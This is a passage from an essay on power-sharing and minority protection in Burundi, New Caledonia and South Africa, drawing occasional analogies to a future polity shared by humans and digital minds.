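In Cyprus, by contrast, the minority's members truly represented it, but neither they nor their Greek Cypriot colleagues had any reason to seek votes from the other community. Reserved human seats in a mostly digital parliament would raise the same choice between having members who truly represent the minority and giving members a reason to seek votes from both groups, since parties led by digital minds could always find compliant humans to fill the seats.

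### Quotas kept while power moves elsewhere

The CNDD-FDD said openly before it came to power that it disliked the quotas. Once in government, it formally met them but worked around them. It split UPRONA and won over part of it, and it banned another party with mostly Tutsi support. An informal group of generals, all Hutu former fighters, increasingly made its most important decisions. The quotas require a number of Tutsi ministers but do not specify which ministries they get, so the party gradually took the most powerful ones.

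The president's office is another gap. The human rights group Ligue Iteka's *Trois ans au pouvoir* (2023) surveyed posts there and found 8 Hutu and 4 Tutsi in 2021, 25 and 4 in 2022, and 24 and 2 in 2023. The Tutsi share fell from a third to a thirteenth, but this may partly reflect which posts were included, since the survey covered more than twice as many in the later years. In all three years, every office-holder surveyed came from the ruling party.

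The army has a rival too. The Imbonerakure, the ruling party's youth league, is partly a militia, and no quota applies to it.

### The crisis of 2015

In April 2015 President Pierre Nkurunziza announced that he would run for a third term. The Arusha Agreement had set a limit of two, but Nkurunziza argued that his first did not count because parliament, not the voters, had elected him in 2005. Large protests followed, and the police suppressed them violently. In May officers led by a Hutu general attempted a coup and failed. Hundreds of people died over the following months, and several hundred thousand fled the country.

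Twenty years earlier, a crisis like this might well have become an ethnic war, but this time both Hutu and Tutsi opposed the third term, and both were among the victims. Some ruling-party leaders used ethnic language and some opponents warned of a coming genocide of Tutsi, but Vandeginste and Raffoul conclude that attempts to mobilise people along ethnic lines had little lasting effect. The mixed parties probably helped to limit ethnic mobilisation, but they did not stop Nkurunziza, who stayed in office until 2020.

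A new constitution in 2018 removed most of the remaining power-sharing between parties. It dropped the two-thirds rule that had given Tutsi members a veto, and replaced the two vice-presidents with one whose role is ceremonial. It kept the ethnic quotas and extended them to the judiciary, which reduced Tutsi influence there because Tutsi had long been dominant. It exempted the feared intelligence service, where a quota could have protected Tutsi.

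### A review with no agreed test

Article 289 of Burundi's 2018 constitution gave the Senate five years to decide whether to end or extend the quotas. When the Senate launched its review in July 2023, its speaker, Emmanuel Sinzohagera, said the five years had begun when the new institutions were in place. The Senate planned to consult people in every province and report to the president. Counting from the 2020 elections, the five years have passed, but the Senate does not seem to have published a conclusion.

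Burundi's leaders never agreed on what the quotas were for. Sinzohagera has argued that Burundians are a single ethnic group, which would make quotas unnecessary and perhaps harmful. Others see them as a remedy for the exclusion of Hutu, which would justify ending them once Hutu had their fair share of posts. UPRONA's leader, Olivier Nkurunziza, sees them as protection for minorities and expects abolition to encourage exclusion. Each side could sign the Arusha agreement for its own reasons, but those reasons now imply different times for ending the quotas. Burundi set a date for the Senate to review the quotas but no test for deciding whether to keep them, and the matter remains unsettled, as it does in Lebanon, where the Taif Agreement set no date for abolishing quotas.

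The people the Senate consulted were less keen on abolishing the quotas than the ruling party's leaders were. At one meeting of ministry officials, most opposed abolition, according to the state newspaper Le Renouveau. At another meeting, the paper reported, some wanted the truth and land commissions to finish their work first, and others thought the elections of 2025 and 2027 left no time to amend the constitution. In October 2026, many participants at a truth commission workshop in Gitega, the political capital, still called the quotas an indispensable safeguard, according to Iwacu.

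### One party, half Hutu and half Tutsi

The parliamentary elections of June and July 2025 met the ethnic rules and left no opposition. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; Burundi* (2026) reports that the CNDD-FDD won 96.5 percent of the vote and every contested seat in both houses. The authorities had kept candidates from UPRONA and the main opposition party, the CNL, out of some contests, and the report describes ballot-stuffing and threats by the Imbonerakure. UPRONA's leader rejected the result and said "we have killed democracy", according to Burundi Times' *CNDD-FDD wins all Senate seats in Burundi’s 2025 elections*.

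The new Senate has five Hutu, five Tutsi and three Twa members, all from the ruling party. It had 39 seats before the government merged 18 provinces into five, according to International IDEA's *Ruling party CNDD-FDD secures all seats in Senate election* (2025). Its job includes checking that the civil service and the security forces obey the quotas. Its ethnic balance seems to suit this work, but its members would have to investigate their own party's government.

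Burundi votes for a president on 3 May 2027, according to Iwacu's *Le mandat du Rapporteur spécial sur les droits de l’homme au Burundi* (2026). The news site AGnews reported that the electoral commission accepted seven candidates in late November 2026 but excluded Agathon Rwasa, a leading opposition figure.

### Why Burundi's shares lasted

Burundi had some advantages over Cyprus. Neither of its groups wanted to join another country, and most Hutu gained from the settlement when it began. Its own politicians also spent years bargaining over the terms. This last difference is smaller than it seems, because foreign mediators pushed hard for a deal at Arusha. The CNDD-FDD also did not take part in those talks, though it helped draft the 2005 constitution.

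But Burundi's quotas have also lasted because they barely constrain the ruling party. The CNDD-FDD can fill every Tutsi seat with a loyal Tutsi. In Cyprus, eight Turkish Cypriot representatives could block a tax, which gave the majority a strong reason to abolish the rules. How long a guarantee lasts is therefore a poor measure of how well it protects a minority. A digital majority might honour a human quota for centuries if it could fill the seats with humans loyal to it.

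The quotas still give Tutsi some protection. Burundi has had no large-scale ethnic violence since 2005, after four decades of repeated massacres. Tutsi remain in parliament, the cabinet and the courts, and a government that wanted to remove them all would have to openly violate the constitution. The army's composition probably matters most, since an army that is half Tutsi could not be relied on to massacre Tutsi.

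They offer much less to an individual who gets into trouble with the state. Between January 2024 and May 2025, UN experts recorded reports of 605 extrajudicial killings and 892 arbitrary detentions, often involving state agents or their proxies. Human Rights Watch found that Imbonerakure members and local officials had discriminated against Tutsi whom they suspected of links with Rwanda or the Congolese rebel group M23. Tutsi members of parliament can do little about this without risking their seats.

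Vandeginste and Raffoul think abolishing the quotas might mostly formalise what has already happened, but warn that it could also end the requirement for mixed lists. Parties could then become all-Hutu or all-Tutsi again, and Burundi would lose the part of the settlement that has probably done most to keep its political crises from becoming ethnic.

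## New Caledonia: closing the electoral roll to newcomers

Cyprus and Burundi gave each group a set share of office, whatever its size. New Caledonia, a French territory of about 270,000 people in the South Pacific, leaves the shares to elections but restricts who can vote in them. Under a 2007 rule, people who settled there after November 1998 could never vote for its main local institutions. The rule was a response to migration, which had already made the indigenous people a minority. Their leaders wanted to stop further arrivals from deciding the territory's future.

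### How the Kanak became a minority

France annexed New Caledonia in 1853, sent convicts and settlers there, and confined the indigenous Kanak to reserves. The Kanak became French citizens in 1946 and gained the vote in stages over the next decade or so. In the 1956 census they were still just over half the population.

| Census | Kanak | European | Total population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 51% | 37% | 68,000 |
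| 1963 | 48% | 39% | 87,000 |
| 1976 | 42% | 38% | 133,000 |
| 1989 | 45% | 34% | 164,000 |
| 1996 | 44% | 34% | 197,000 |
| 2009 | 40% | 29% | 246,000 |
| 2014 | 39% | 27% | 269,000 |
| 2019 | 41% | 24% | 271,000 |

(Most of the rest are Pacific islanders from elsewhere, Asians, and people who gave a mixed or "Caledonian" identity. The 2004 census left out the question because President Jacques Chirac objected to it.)

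The number of Kanak more than tripled between 1956 and 2019, but the rest of the population grew faster. Most of the fall in their share came between 1956 and 1976, when a nickel boom drew workers from mainland France and other Pacific islands. The Kanak share dropped by about nine percentage points in those twenty years, almost exactly as fast as the Protestant share later fell in Northern Ireland. But France controlled immigration to New Caledonia and had a stake in the outcome. In 1972 the prime minister, Pierre Messmer, recommended more immigration from the mainland to head off Kanak nationalism.

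Most Kanak favour independence, most other residents oppose it, and the two camps are close enough in size for a few thousand votes to matter.

### The accords of 1988 and 1998

At talks in 1983, Kanak leaders accepted that other long-established communities, whom they called "victims of history", could help decide the territory's future, but not that recent arrivals could. In 1987 France held an independence referendum open to anyone with three years' residence. The main pro-independence coalition, the Kanak and Socialist National Liberation Front (FLNKS), boycotted it, and 98 percent of those voting chose to stay French. The following year militants took gendarmes hostage on the island of Ouvéa, and 19 Kanak and two soldiers died when French forces attacked the cave where the militants were holding the hostages.

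The two sides' leaders, Jean-Marie Tjibaou and Jacques Lafleur, signed the Matignon Accords weeks later. The accords put off the independence vote for ten years and limited it to people already living in New Caledonia in 1988. A Kanak opponent of the deal killed Tjibaou in 1989, but the deal survived. As 1998 approached, both camps preferred to avoid an all-or-nothing vote, so they negotiated the Nouméa Accord instead. It provided for a gradual transfer of powers from Paris and up to three referendums on independence. In November 1998, 72 percent of voters approved it.

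The two accords contain most of Lijphart's devices. Matignon set up three provinces with wide powers. The South includes Nouméa, the capital, and most of the European population. The North and the Loyalty Islands are mostly Kanak, and pro-independence parties have run both provinces since 1989. The 54-member Congress, which passes laws for the whole territory, takes 32 members from the southern assembly, 15 from the northern and seven from the islands. The South has about three quarters of the population but 59 percent of the seats, so residents of the other two provinces have roughly twice as many seats per person as southerners.

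Congress elects the government by proportional representation, so any sizeable group of parties gets ministers, as in Northern Ireland. The ministers decide by majority vote. A customary senate, with two members from each of eight traditional Kanak areas, reviews laws on Kanak land, custom and family status. It can make Congress reconsider them, but Congress makes the final decision.

Neither camp has a general veto. The Kanak's main protection against a growing population was the rule about who could vote.

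### Ten years' residence and *Py v. France*

France keeps a general electoral roll in New Caledonia for presidential, parliamentary and municipal elections. The Nouméa Accord added two special rolls, one for the independence referendums and one for the provincial assemblies and Congress. Chauchat (2017) describes the provincial roll's ten-year residence requirement as the less severe of the two. Newcomers generally needed twenty years of residence to vote on independence.

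Bruno Py, a law lecturer, took a post in Nouméa in 1995 that required him to live in the territory. Officials refused to put him on the roll for the 1999 provincial election because he had not lived there for ten years. He took his case to the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgment in *Py v. France* (2005) is still the main judicial defence of restricting a local electorate in this way.

France argued that the right to vote for a legislature did not apply because Congress was not one. The Court disagreed, since Congress could pass laws that carried prison sentences. It accepted that states may set residence tests and that France had a legitimate aim. Local representatives had feared that recent arrivals with weak ties to the territory would swing the results.

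The length of the residence test was harder to justify. European human rights bodies had earlier accepted four years in Trentino-Alto Adige, an Italian region with protected linguistic minorities. New Caledonia required ten years, or two full terms of Congress, and the Court said that this "might appear disproportionate to the aim pursued". The Court unanimously upheld the rule, but only because the European Convention on Human Rights allows for "local requirements" in overseas territories. The judges accepted as local requirements that New Caledonia was in transition to self-determination and that the residence test had helped to calm a bloody conflict.

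The judgment is narrow. It upheld a ten-year wait during a transition, when the rule excluded 7.5 percent of voters by France's count. France also told the Court that most of those excluded did not intend to stay. But Christian Boyer, secretary of an association of excluded voters, told the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ that the ruling left open the possibility of freezing the electorate, and France froze it two years later.

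### The freeze of 2007

Loyalists, who want to remain French, thought the Nouméa Accord let anyone join the provincial roll after ten years, while pro-independence leaders thought it had closed the roll to people who arrived after 1998. France's Constitutional Council took the loyalists' view in 1999, but in February 2007 the French parliament wrote the pro-independence reading into the constitution. A loyalist's 2024 report to the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, calls this a unilateral decision made without consensus.

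A nurse who moved from Lyon to Nouméa in 1997 could vote from 2007 under either the rolling rule or the freeze. One who moved in 2000 could vote from 2010 under the rolling rule, but never under the freeze. If the second nurse had a child in Nouméa with another recent arrival, the child could not vote under the freeze either.

Gosselin (2026), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des lois constitutionnelles*, a report for the same house, sets out the rules in full. A French citizen on the general roll can vote in provincial elections on any of these grounds:

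- They qualified for the November 1998 vote on the Accord, which generally meant living in New Caledonia since 1988.
- They were on the 1998 list of residents who had arrived too late for that vote, and have since completed ten years' residence.
- They turned 18 after October 1998 and had already lived there for ten years by 1998.
- They turned 18 after October 1998 and have a parent who qualified for the 1998 vote.
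- They turned 18 after October 1998, have a parent on the list of late arrivals, and have ten years' residence themselves.
- They were born in New Caledonia. Parliament added this ground in May 2026.

Just before that last change, the provincial roll had 181,188 voters and the general roll 218,789. The freeze shut out 37,492 people, or 17 percent of the general roll. Of these, 10,569 were born in New Caledonia, including 4,145 with customary civil status, which places Kanak under a separate family law. The rule was meant to protect the Kanak, but it excluded several thousand of them because people born in New Caledonia also had to meet residence or parentage requirements.

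The change added 10,519 voters, according to Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Provinciales : ces natifs qui votent pour la première fois* (2026). The freeze still excludes roughly 27,000 people, about 12 percent of the general roll. These figures leave out foreigners and anyone who never registered.

### Three referendums

The referendum roll also left out recent arrivals, though it included some people the provincial roll did not. In 2021 it had 185,004 voters, about 35,000 fewer than the general roll.

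| Date | For independence | Against | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2018 | 43.3% | 56.7% | 81% |
| 4 October 2020 | 46.7% | 53.3% | 86% |
| 12 December 2021 | 3.5% | 96.5% | 44% |

Voters rejected independence twice on high turnouts, even though most newcomers were barred from voting. But the margin shrank from about 18,000 votes to 10,000, and pro-independence leaders thought they could win the third vote.

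New Caledonia had largely kept Covid-19 out until it spread there in September 2021. The outbreak killed about 280 people, mostly Kanak and other Pacific islanders. Kanak mourning customs involve long gatherings, and the customary senate declared a year of mourning. Pro-independence parties asked France to postpone the referendum because they could not campaign properly. France refused, and the parties called on their supporters to stay at home. Fewer than 5 percent of voters took part in the Loyalty Islands.

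About 76,000 people voted against independence in 2021, only about 6,000 fewer than the year before. The loyalists might well have won again on a full turnout, and the FLNKS would have found a third narrow defeat much harder to dismiss. Instead, the FLNKS refused to recognise the last result, while loyalists said New Caledonia had chosen France three times. The Accord provided only that the parties would meet to discuss the situation if voters rejected independence three times.

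### The attempt to open the roll

The Accord's institutions and its frozen roll stayed in place after 2021. In early 2024 the French government proposed a constitutional amendment to admit to the roll anyone born in New Caledonia or resident there for ten years. This would have restored the rolling rule and added about 25,000 voters. The Senate passed it in April. On 13 May, as the National Assembly debated it, riots broke out in and around Nouméa. The Assembly passed the bill the following night.

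Crowds burned shops, factories and schools over the following weeks, and France declared a state of emergency. Members of parliament quoted in Gosselin's report put deaths at 14 or 15 and the damage at €1.2 billion, or more than €4,000 per resident. President Emmanuel Macron suspended the reform in June, and by October the prime minister had dropped it, as PINA's *New Caledonia’s controversial constitutional reform will not go ahead* (2024) reports.

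Emmanuel Tjibaou, a pro-independence deputy and a son of the leader who signed at Matignon, told an Assemblée nationale committee that the debate on the bill had triggered the uprising. The bill was probably not the only cause, since the nickel industry was also in crisis and many young Kanak were out of work. But in Gosselin's report, a deputy of the far-right National Rally and one of the radical left both blame the government for forcing the change through.

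### Bougival and the election of June 2026

In July 2025 negotiators from all the main parties signed a new agreement at Bougival, near Paris. It would have created a "State of New Caledonia" within the French constitution, with its own nationality, and partly reopened the provincial roll. According to the Sénat's summary, the constitutional bill to carry it out first required approval by the restricted referendum electorate, so people already entitled to vote would have decided whether to admit more. This would have answered one of the main Kanak objections to the 2024 bill, that the French government had tried to change the electorate without the consent of existing voters.

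It was not enough for the FLNKS. According to *Nouveaux rapports de force en Nouvelle-Calédonie* (2026), from the Basque nationalist magazine Enbata, FLNKS negotiators had signed reluctantly, and the coalition withdrew in August after consulting its members. Two more moderate pro-independence parties, Palika and the UPM, had left the FLNKS after the riots and continued to support the agreement. In January 2026 they, the loyalists and the government supplemented it with the Élysée-Oudinot accord, but on 2 April the Assembly rejected the bill without debating its contents.

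The provincial election was already two years late, and the Constitutional Council would not allow it to be postponed past 28 June. Parliament settled for a smaller change, admitting native-born voters to the roll. The Senate approved it by 304 votes to 20, and New Caledonia's Congress supported it by 25 to 14, with 13 abstentions. The group led by the FLNKS voted no because it wanted any change to be part of a full settlement. The hardest-line loyalists abstained because the bill left out voters' spouses. The government had wanted to admit up to 1,800 spouses of at least five years, but parliament refused.

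Enbata reports that in June the loyalists' joint list won more than half the vote in the South and 28 of the 40 seats in its assembly. The FLNKS won seven, and Palika and the UPM, which ran separately, won none. In July the loyalists and Éveil océanien, a party with roots among migrants from the French islands of Wallis and Futuna, announced a deal that would give them a majority in Congress and government. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Comment l’Éveil océanien et Les Loyalistes-Le Rassemblement ont trouvé un "accord de gouvernance"* (2026) says that the two sides set aside their differences over the territory's status.

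Few supporters of independence still defend the Bougival agreement. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *L’UPM acte la fin de Bougival et se tourne vers 2027* (2026) reports that the UPM said in August that the agreement belonged to the past. The party still wants the state and nationality that the agreement promised. In late November the French minister for overseas territories, Naïma Moutchou, accepted the local parties' wish not to resume talks before Macron's term ends in 2027. Les Nouvelles Calédoniennes' *Avenir institutionnel* (2026) reports that Moutchou still expects some changes to the law in the meantime.

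### Whose consent should count?

The Kanak case for restricting the vote rests on France's control of immigration. A country that fears that newcomers will outvote its citizens can admit fewer of them or delay their citizenship. The Kanak could do neither, because the arrivals were already French citizens and France decided who could come. Restricting the electoral roll was the only protection available to them. Without it, a state that opposed independence could have changed the result by sending people, as Messmer had proposed. Tjibaou calls the restricted roll a tool of peace rather than a privilege for one community. Its defenders add that the Kanak had already conceded a great deal by agreeing to share self-determination with the settlers' descendants.

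This argument is strong for a vote on independence, which may happen only a few times and is very hard to reverse. It is weaker for provincial elections, because Congress sets taxes and the provinces make many of the decisions that affect daily life. Someone who has paid taxes there for twenty years has a good claim to vote for the people who set them, whatever Messmer intended. Their children have a stronger claim, since they did not choose to move there and may know no other home.

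Some supporters of opening the roll are less careful with the numbers. In Gosselin's report, the conservative deputy Patrick Hetzel describes nearly one voter in five as native-born and shut out of the election. The true figure was just under one in twenty, because most people on the excluded list were born elsewhere. Moutchou warned that the electorate could gradually die out under the freeze, but the provincial roll had grown by 74 percent since 1998 as voters' children came of age.

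The two sides are closer on admitting native-born residents to the electoral roll than the riots suggest. Tjibaou told the committee that the FLNKS had agreed to a proposal to admit them. In 2026 the FLNKS objected to doing so outside a wider agreement, because the closed roll was one of its few sources of leverage. Excluded residents were still waiting for the vote partly because their exclusion was useful in negotiating other issues.

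### How a ten-year wait became a lifetime

The freeze was tolerable at first partly because it changed little. At the 2009 provincial election, the first held under it, a voter who had moved to New Caledonia needed about ten and a half years' residence, compared with ten under the old rule. But because the cut-off date stayed fixed, the required residence grew longer with each passing year.

| Provincial election | Latest arrival under the ten-year rule | Latest arrival under the freeze | Residence needed under the freeze | Share of general roll excluded |
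|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2009 | May 1999 | November 1998 | 10½ years | 12% |
| May 2014 | May 2004 | November 1998 | 15½ years | 13% |
| May 2019 | May 2009 | November 1998 | 20½ years | 19% |
| June 2026 | June 2016 | November 1998 | 27½ years | 17%, or 12% after the reform |

(The 2019 figure exaggerates the trend, because officials automatically added many people to the general roll for the 2018 referendum. The excluded share fell after 2024 partly because people left.)

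The children of people who arrived after 1998 also began to turn 18, so a rule meant to exclude officials on short postings increasingly excluded people who had never lived anywhere else.

Other features made the restriction easier to accept. Excluded residents could still vote for mayors and for France's president and parliament. Unlike Palestinian refugees in Lebanon, they kept the right to own property and practise a profession. Above all, the freeze was supposed to be temporary. In return for accepting it, loyalists got peace and a long delay before any vote on independence. Once the three referendums were over, loyalists had less to gain from keeping to the agreement, while the FLNKS had no reason to give up the protection of the freeze without a new agreement.

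French courts have continued to uphold the freeze. The Constitutional Council did so in September 2025, in a case that, according to RNZ (2025), originated with a mainly pro-French voters' association. In December the Cour de cassation (2025), France's highest civil court, held that international treaties could not override an electorate defined in the constitution itself. But the Conseil d'État, the government's legal adviser, had warned in 2023 that the restriction would, over time, go further than the Nouméa Accord required. The argument that persuaded the Strasbourg judges in *Py* also weakens with each year that the transition continues with no end in sight.

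A better rule might have kept the ten-year wait for provincial elections and a fixed electorate for the referendums, with a date for reviewing both. Some newcomers would have gained the right to vote for Congress each year, which the FLNKS opposed, but they would not have been able to vote on independence.

New Caledonia's freeze also depended on slow human reproduction. It admitted the voters' descendants, which drew no objection because families in both camps grow at roughly similar rates. If a digital population were on the roll when it closed, the same rule would admit every copy its members made, unless copies shared their original's vote. Excluding the copies could soon disenfranchise most of the population. Suppose humans and digital minds were equal in number when the roll closed, and only the digital minds grew, doubling every year. The freeze would exclude a third of the population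 after one year and 94 percent after five, so a restriction that New Caledonia took two decades to outgrow would become indefensible almost at once.

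## South Africa's 1983 constitution: group autonomy designed by a ruling minority

New Caledonia's frozen roll protected a people who had lost control of their country to settlers, but in South Africa the settlers' descendants were a minority who ran the state. White South Africans were about 15 percent of the population in 1983, when their parliament adopted a constitution that gave Indian and Coloured citizens separate chambers. (Coloured was the official term for people of mixed ancestry, and many still use it.) Black South Africans, nearly three quarters of the population, got no vote.

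The new constitution used much of the vocabulary of power-sharing. The preamble to the Republic of South Africa Constitution Act (1983) lists "the self-determination of population groups and peoples" among the country's goals. According to Bogaards's *Power-Sharing in Südafrika* (2003), the plan was first proposed in 1977 by the National Party, which had ruled since 1948 and built apartheid, the system of racial separation. White voters, the only people given a referendum on the plan, approved it by about two to one in November 1983.

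### Four white votes, two Coloured, one Indian

The white House of Assembly had 178 members, the Coloured House of Representatives 85 and the Indian House of Delegates 45. The three chambers chose members of joint bodies in a fixed ratio of about 4:2:1. This was roughly proportional to the sizes of the three groups, but because it left out the Black majority, it gave the white chamber 57 percent of the joint vote.

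An electoral college of 50 white, 25 Coloured and 13 Indian members elected the State President. Each chamber chose its delegates by majority vote, so a party with a majority in the white chamber could fill all 50 places. Only that chamber's 166 directly elected members could vote for its delegates, and 84 of them could therefore pick the president even if every Coloured and Indian member objected. The president appointed and dismissed ministers at will. P. W. Botha, the first to hold the new office, brought the leaders of the largest Coloured and Indian parties into the cabinet but gave neither a national department to run.

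Each chamber could legislate alone on its group's "own affairs", such as schools, hospitals, housing and welfare. Everything else was a "general affair" for all three. But general laws limited what a chamber could do with its own affairs. A Coloured minister could run Coloured schools, for instance, but general laws set teachers' pay, exam standards and the rules for school funding. The Coloured chamber could build houses in areas that the law reserved for Coloured people, but it could not open a white suburb to them. Unlike the Communal Chambers in Cyprus, none of the three chambers could levy its own taxes.

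The president decided whether a matter was an own affair or a general one. Courts could check that he had consulted the right people, but they could not overrule his decision.

### How the white side broke deadlocks

If the chambers disagreed on a general bill, the president could send it to the President's Council, whose approval was enough to make it law.

| Who chose the members | Seats |
|---|---|
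| White chamber | 20 |
| Coloured chamber | 10 |
| Indian chamber | 5 |
| President, freely | 15 |
| Opposition parties in the three chambers | 10 |

The white chamber's delegates and the members chosen by the president held 35 of the 60 seats on the President's Council. Together they could pass a bill that both other chambers had rejected, even if the other 25 members voted against it. The president could also give a chamber as little as two weeks to deal with a bill, after which the chamber counted as having rejected the bill. In theory the Council could have imposed a Coloured chamber's bill on the white chamber, but only if the president chose to refer it. In 1986 the Coloured and Indian chambers refused to pass two bills that extended the government's security powers, and the Council approved both.

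Under the Constitution Act, if a chamber could not function because its members had resigned or stayed away, Parliament consisted of the remaining chambers. A walkout therefore could not have stopped Parliament, whereas in Northern Ireland one can bring down the executive.

The two smaller chambers did have one real veto. Amending the most important clauses required a majority of all the members of each chamber, and the president could not send such a bill to the Council. Botha therefore needed their consent when he wanted to postpone the general election due in 1989. The main Coloured party would not agree unless he repealed the law that segregated residential areas. He refused, and the election went ahead.

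The same rule let the white chamber block any extension of the vote to Black people. The equal status of English and Afrikaans was even harder to change, since that required a two-thirds majority in every chamber.

### The homelands

The government held that Black people would have political rights in countries of their own. It had divided them by language and ancestry into ten supposed nations and assigned each a homeland. Together the homelands covered about 13 percent of South Africa's land. Between 1976 and 1981 the government declared four of them independent, though no other country recognised them. Millions of people lost their South African citizenship as a result, including many who had never lived in the homeland officials assigned to them. In 1978 the responsible minister, Connie Mulder, told parliament that when the policy was complete there would be no Black South African citizens.

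The homelands had the fullest possible territorial autonomy on paper, but they had too little good land and industry to support their people, so they depended on subsidies from the central government and on wages that residents earned in white areas. About half of Black South Africans lived outside the homelands anyway. The 1983 constitution gave them no chamber and assigned the "control and administration of Black affairs" to the president. Separate jurisdictions for digital minds could likewise provide little real autonomy if humans drew the borders and kept control of the power stations.

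The division into ten nations was also politically useful, because if Zulus, Xhosas and Tswanas were separate peoples, South Africa had no majority and white people were one minority among many. This idea has some merit. Chandra argues in *Majoritarianism Without Majorities* that ethnic majorities in general are census labels placed on a collection of minorities. But the government split only the Black population this way. It counted English- and Afrikaans-speaking whites as one group, although they had fought a war against each other at the start of the twentieth century.

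### The 1984 elections and the end of the system

In August 1983, hundreds of community groups, churches, unions and student organisations formed the United Democratic Front to oppose the constitution. The Front called for a boycott of the first Coloured and Indian elections, held a year later. About 30 percent of registered Coloured voters and 20 percent of registered Indian voters took part. Many eligible adults had not registered, so turnout among all those eligible was below a fifth in both groups.

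An uprising began in the Black townships south of Johannesburg on 3 September 1984, the day the constitution took effect. A rent increase set it off, but the new constitution had made the exclusion of Black people more obvious by including everyone else. The revolt spread across the country. The government declared a state of emergency in many districts in 1985 and nationwide in 1986, while foreign banks and governments cut off loans and trade.

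Botha's successor, F. W. de Klerk, legalised the African National Congress (ANC) in February 1990 and released its best-known leader, Nelson Mandela. In a 1992 referendum, about two thirds of white voters authorised the government to negotiate an end to apartheid (Shapiro, 1994, *Letter from South Africa*). The three chambers lasted just under ten years, until 1994. Opposition to them helped end apartheid, as did sanctions, a weak economy and the end of the Cold War. The constitution was meant to win over two minorities, but most of their members did not vote.

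### Lijphart's defence of his theory

Lijphart rejected the 1983 constitution in *Power-Sharing in South Africa* (1985). Bogaards summarises his four main objections. The constitution denied representation to the Black majority, and it gave Coloured and Indian people no effective veto. The state defined the groups by race instead of leaving them free to organise themselves. The constitution also entrenched the dominance of white people, especially Afrikaners and the National Party. Lijphart concluded that it was at best "quasi-consociational", and other scholars called it "sham consociationalism".

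The first two objections are decisive, because a grand coalition cannot leave out most of the population and a veto must bind the other side. The third is less clear-cut, because Lebanon and Cyprus also wrote their groups into law. But most members of those groups accepted the labels and had long had their own religious institutions and leaders. In South Africa, many people classified as Coloured rejected the category altogether, and officials reclassified hundreds of people from one race to another every year.

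Critics replied that the government had nonetheless drawn on Lijphart's theory to describe its policy in respectable language. The constitution was commonly linked to the theory. Van der Vyver's (1986) law-journal article, *The 1983 constitution*, for example, had the subtitle "an exercise in consociationalism". Bogaards reports that the constitution damaged the theory's reputation, and that the ANC and some academics feared any power-sharing would make ethnicity the main principle of political life. Some of Lijphart's own phrases were also easy to misuse. In 1980 he wrote that a majority segment was a problem for consociational democracy, and that constitutional engineers should "neutralize this element as much as possible". He wanted to do this with everyone voting, but a government that had already neutralised the majority by denying it the vote could cite the sentence in its own defence.

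Lijphart was not responsible for apartheid, and the 1983 constitution clearly failed by the standards of his theory. But a government can use some of his devices without the others, and autonomy used this way can exclude people. The National Party adopted group autonomy and proportional shares, which took little power from it, and left out the inclusive coalition and the mutual veto, which would have ended its control.

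### The unity government of 1994

The Constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1993), an interim text that the ANC, the National Party and others negotiated, took effect on 27 April 1994, during the country's first election open to all adults. Its rules for sharing office did not mention race. Any party with at least 5 percent of the seats in the National Assembly could claim a proportional share of the cabinet, and any party with at least 20 percent could name a deputy president.

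| Party | Share of vote | Seats (of 400) | Ministers (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANC | 62.7% | 252 | 18 |
| National Party | 20.4% | 82 | 6 |
| Inkatha Freedom Party | 10.5% | 43 | 3 |

Mandela became president, with de Klerk as one of two deputy presidents. Inkatha, a mainly Zulu party, had joined the election only a week before it began. The National Party had wanted a veto in the cabinet, but the constitution provided only that ministers should seek consensus. The smaller parties' real protection was that parliament needed a two-thirds majority to adopt a permanent constitution, which the ANC did not have on its own.

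According to Bogaards, Lijphart described the interim constitution as perfectly consociational, with the lack of federalism as its only weakness. Lijphart also dated South African power-sharing from 1994 and thought it was the only settlement on his list inspired by an earlier example. Calling the constitution perfectly consociational is generous, since the ANC could pass ordinary laws alone with its 63 percent of the seats, and Bogaards cites critics who found neither a real mutual veto nor much group autonomy.

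The permanent constitution dropped the requirement for a coalition. The day after parliament adopted it in May 1996, de Klerk announced that the National Party would leave the government, which it did at the end of June. Its ministers had found that they shared the blame for decisions they could rarely change. The party won only 7 percent of the vote in 1999 and later merged into the ANC. Inkatha stayed in government, and the ANC invited it back in 1999 even though the ANC alone was then one seat short of a two-thirds majority. The political scientist Adrian Guelke described the power-sharing of the 1990s as "designed to smoothen the path to majority rule".

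White South Africans thus gave up a monopoly of power for a temporary share of it, while Burundi's Tutsi, a minority of about the same relative size, got quotas with no end date. The difference partly reflects what each minority had to fear. White South Africans kept most of the country's wealth, and Lijphart thought their economic power partly offset Black political power. They also had a bill of rights and independent courts. When the ANC lost its majority in 2024, it formed a coalition that included the Democratic Alliance, which most white voters support, although no law required it to.

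### The case for giving a persistent minority more

If white South Africans had no claim to rule, did they have any claim to more than 15 percent of the votes? Thomas Christiano offers one of the fullest philosophical defences of special protection for minorities, and he starts from equality. People in a political society disagree about justice, and their views tend to favour their own interests. *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (Christiano 2011) argues that such a society must therefore treat its members as equals in a way that all of them can see, and that giving everyone an equal say does this.

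An equal vote is not enough for a group that almost never gets its way. Its members can vote and campaign, but they have no effective means of shaping the law. Voting therefore does little to help them correct others' bias or feel at home in their society, which are among the reasons for giving people a vote. Christiano concludes that when a group is persistently in the minority, this is itself a breach of equality and weakens the majority's right to the group's obedience. He proposes partial autonomy or strong rights to consultation as remedies, even if the majority is sincere and violates nobody's rights, as may be the case for some indigenous peoples.

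Ten (2011), in *The Limits of Democratic Authority*, asks why persistent minorities should get this special treatment when migrants or prisoners can suffer worse injustice from a democratic majority. A minority may also lose every time because of how interests happen to cluster, without anyone treating its members as inferior. Christiano's theory also requires that no group's interests fall below some minimum, and Ten thinks this makes democracy's authority depend on outcomes much more than Christiano intended.

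That minimum makes the theory more useful here. After 1994 white South Africans were a very persistent minority in national elections, but most remained far above any plausible minimum, so their claim to extra power was weak. Coloured and Indian people had a much stronger claim in 1984, and Black people had the strongest, which was to have a vote at all.

Abizadeh (2021), in *Counter-Majoritarian Democracy*, argues that members of a persistent minority have less power than other voters even when every vote counts equally. In a hypothetical country with 2,000,001 white voters and 1,000,000 Black voters who always vote as opposing blocs, a white voter, unlike a Black voter, can expect to have a majority on their side whatever they come to want, because the same social forces shape other white voters' views. Abizadeh calls this the power of numbers. If he is right, unequal rules such as federalism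 can sometimes make democracy more equal. He limits the argument to groups defined by their place in society, such as race, language or region, because otherwise every unpopular party could demand extra seats.

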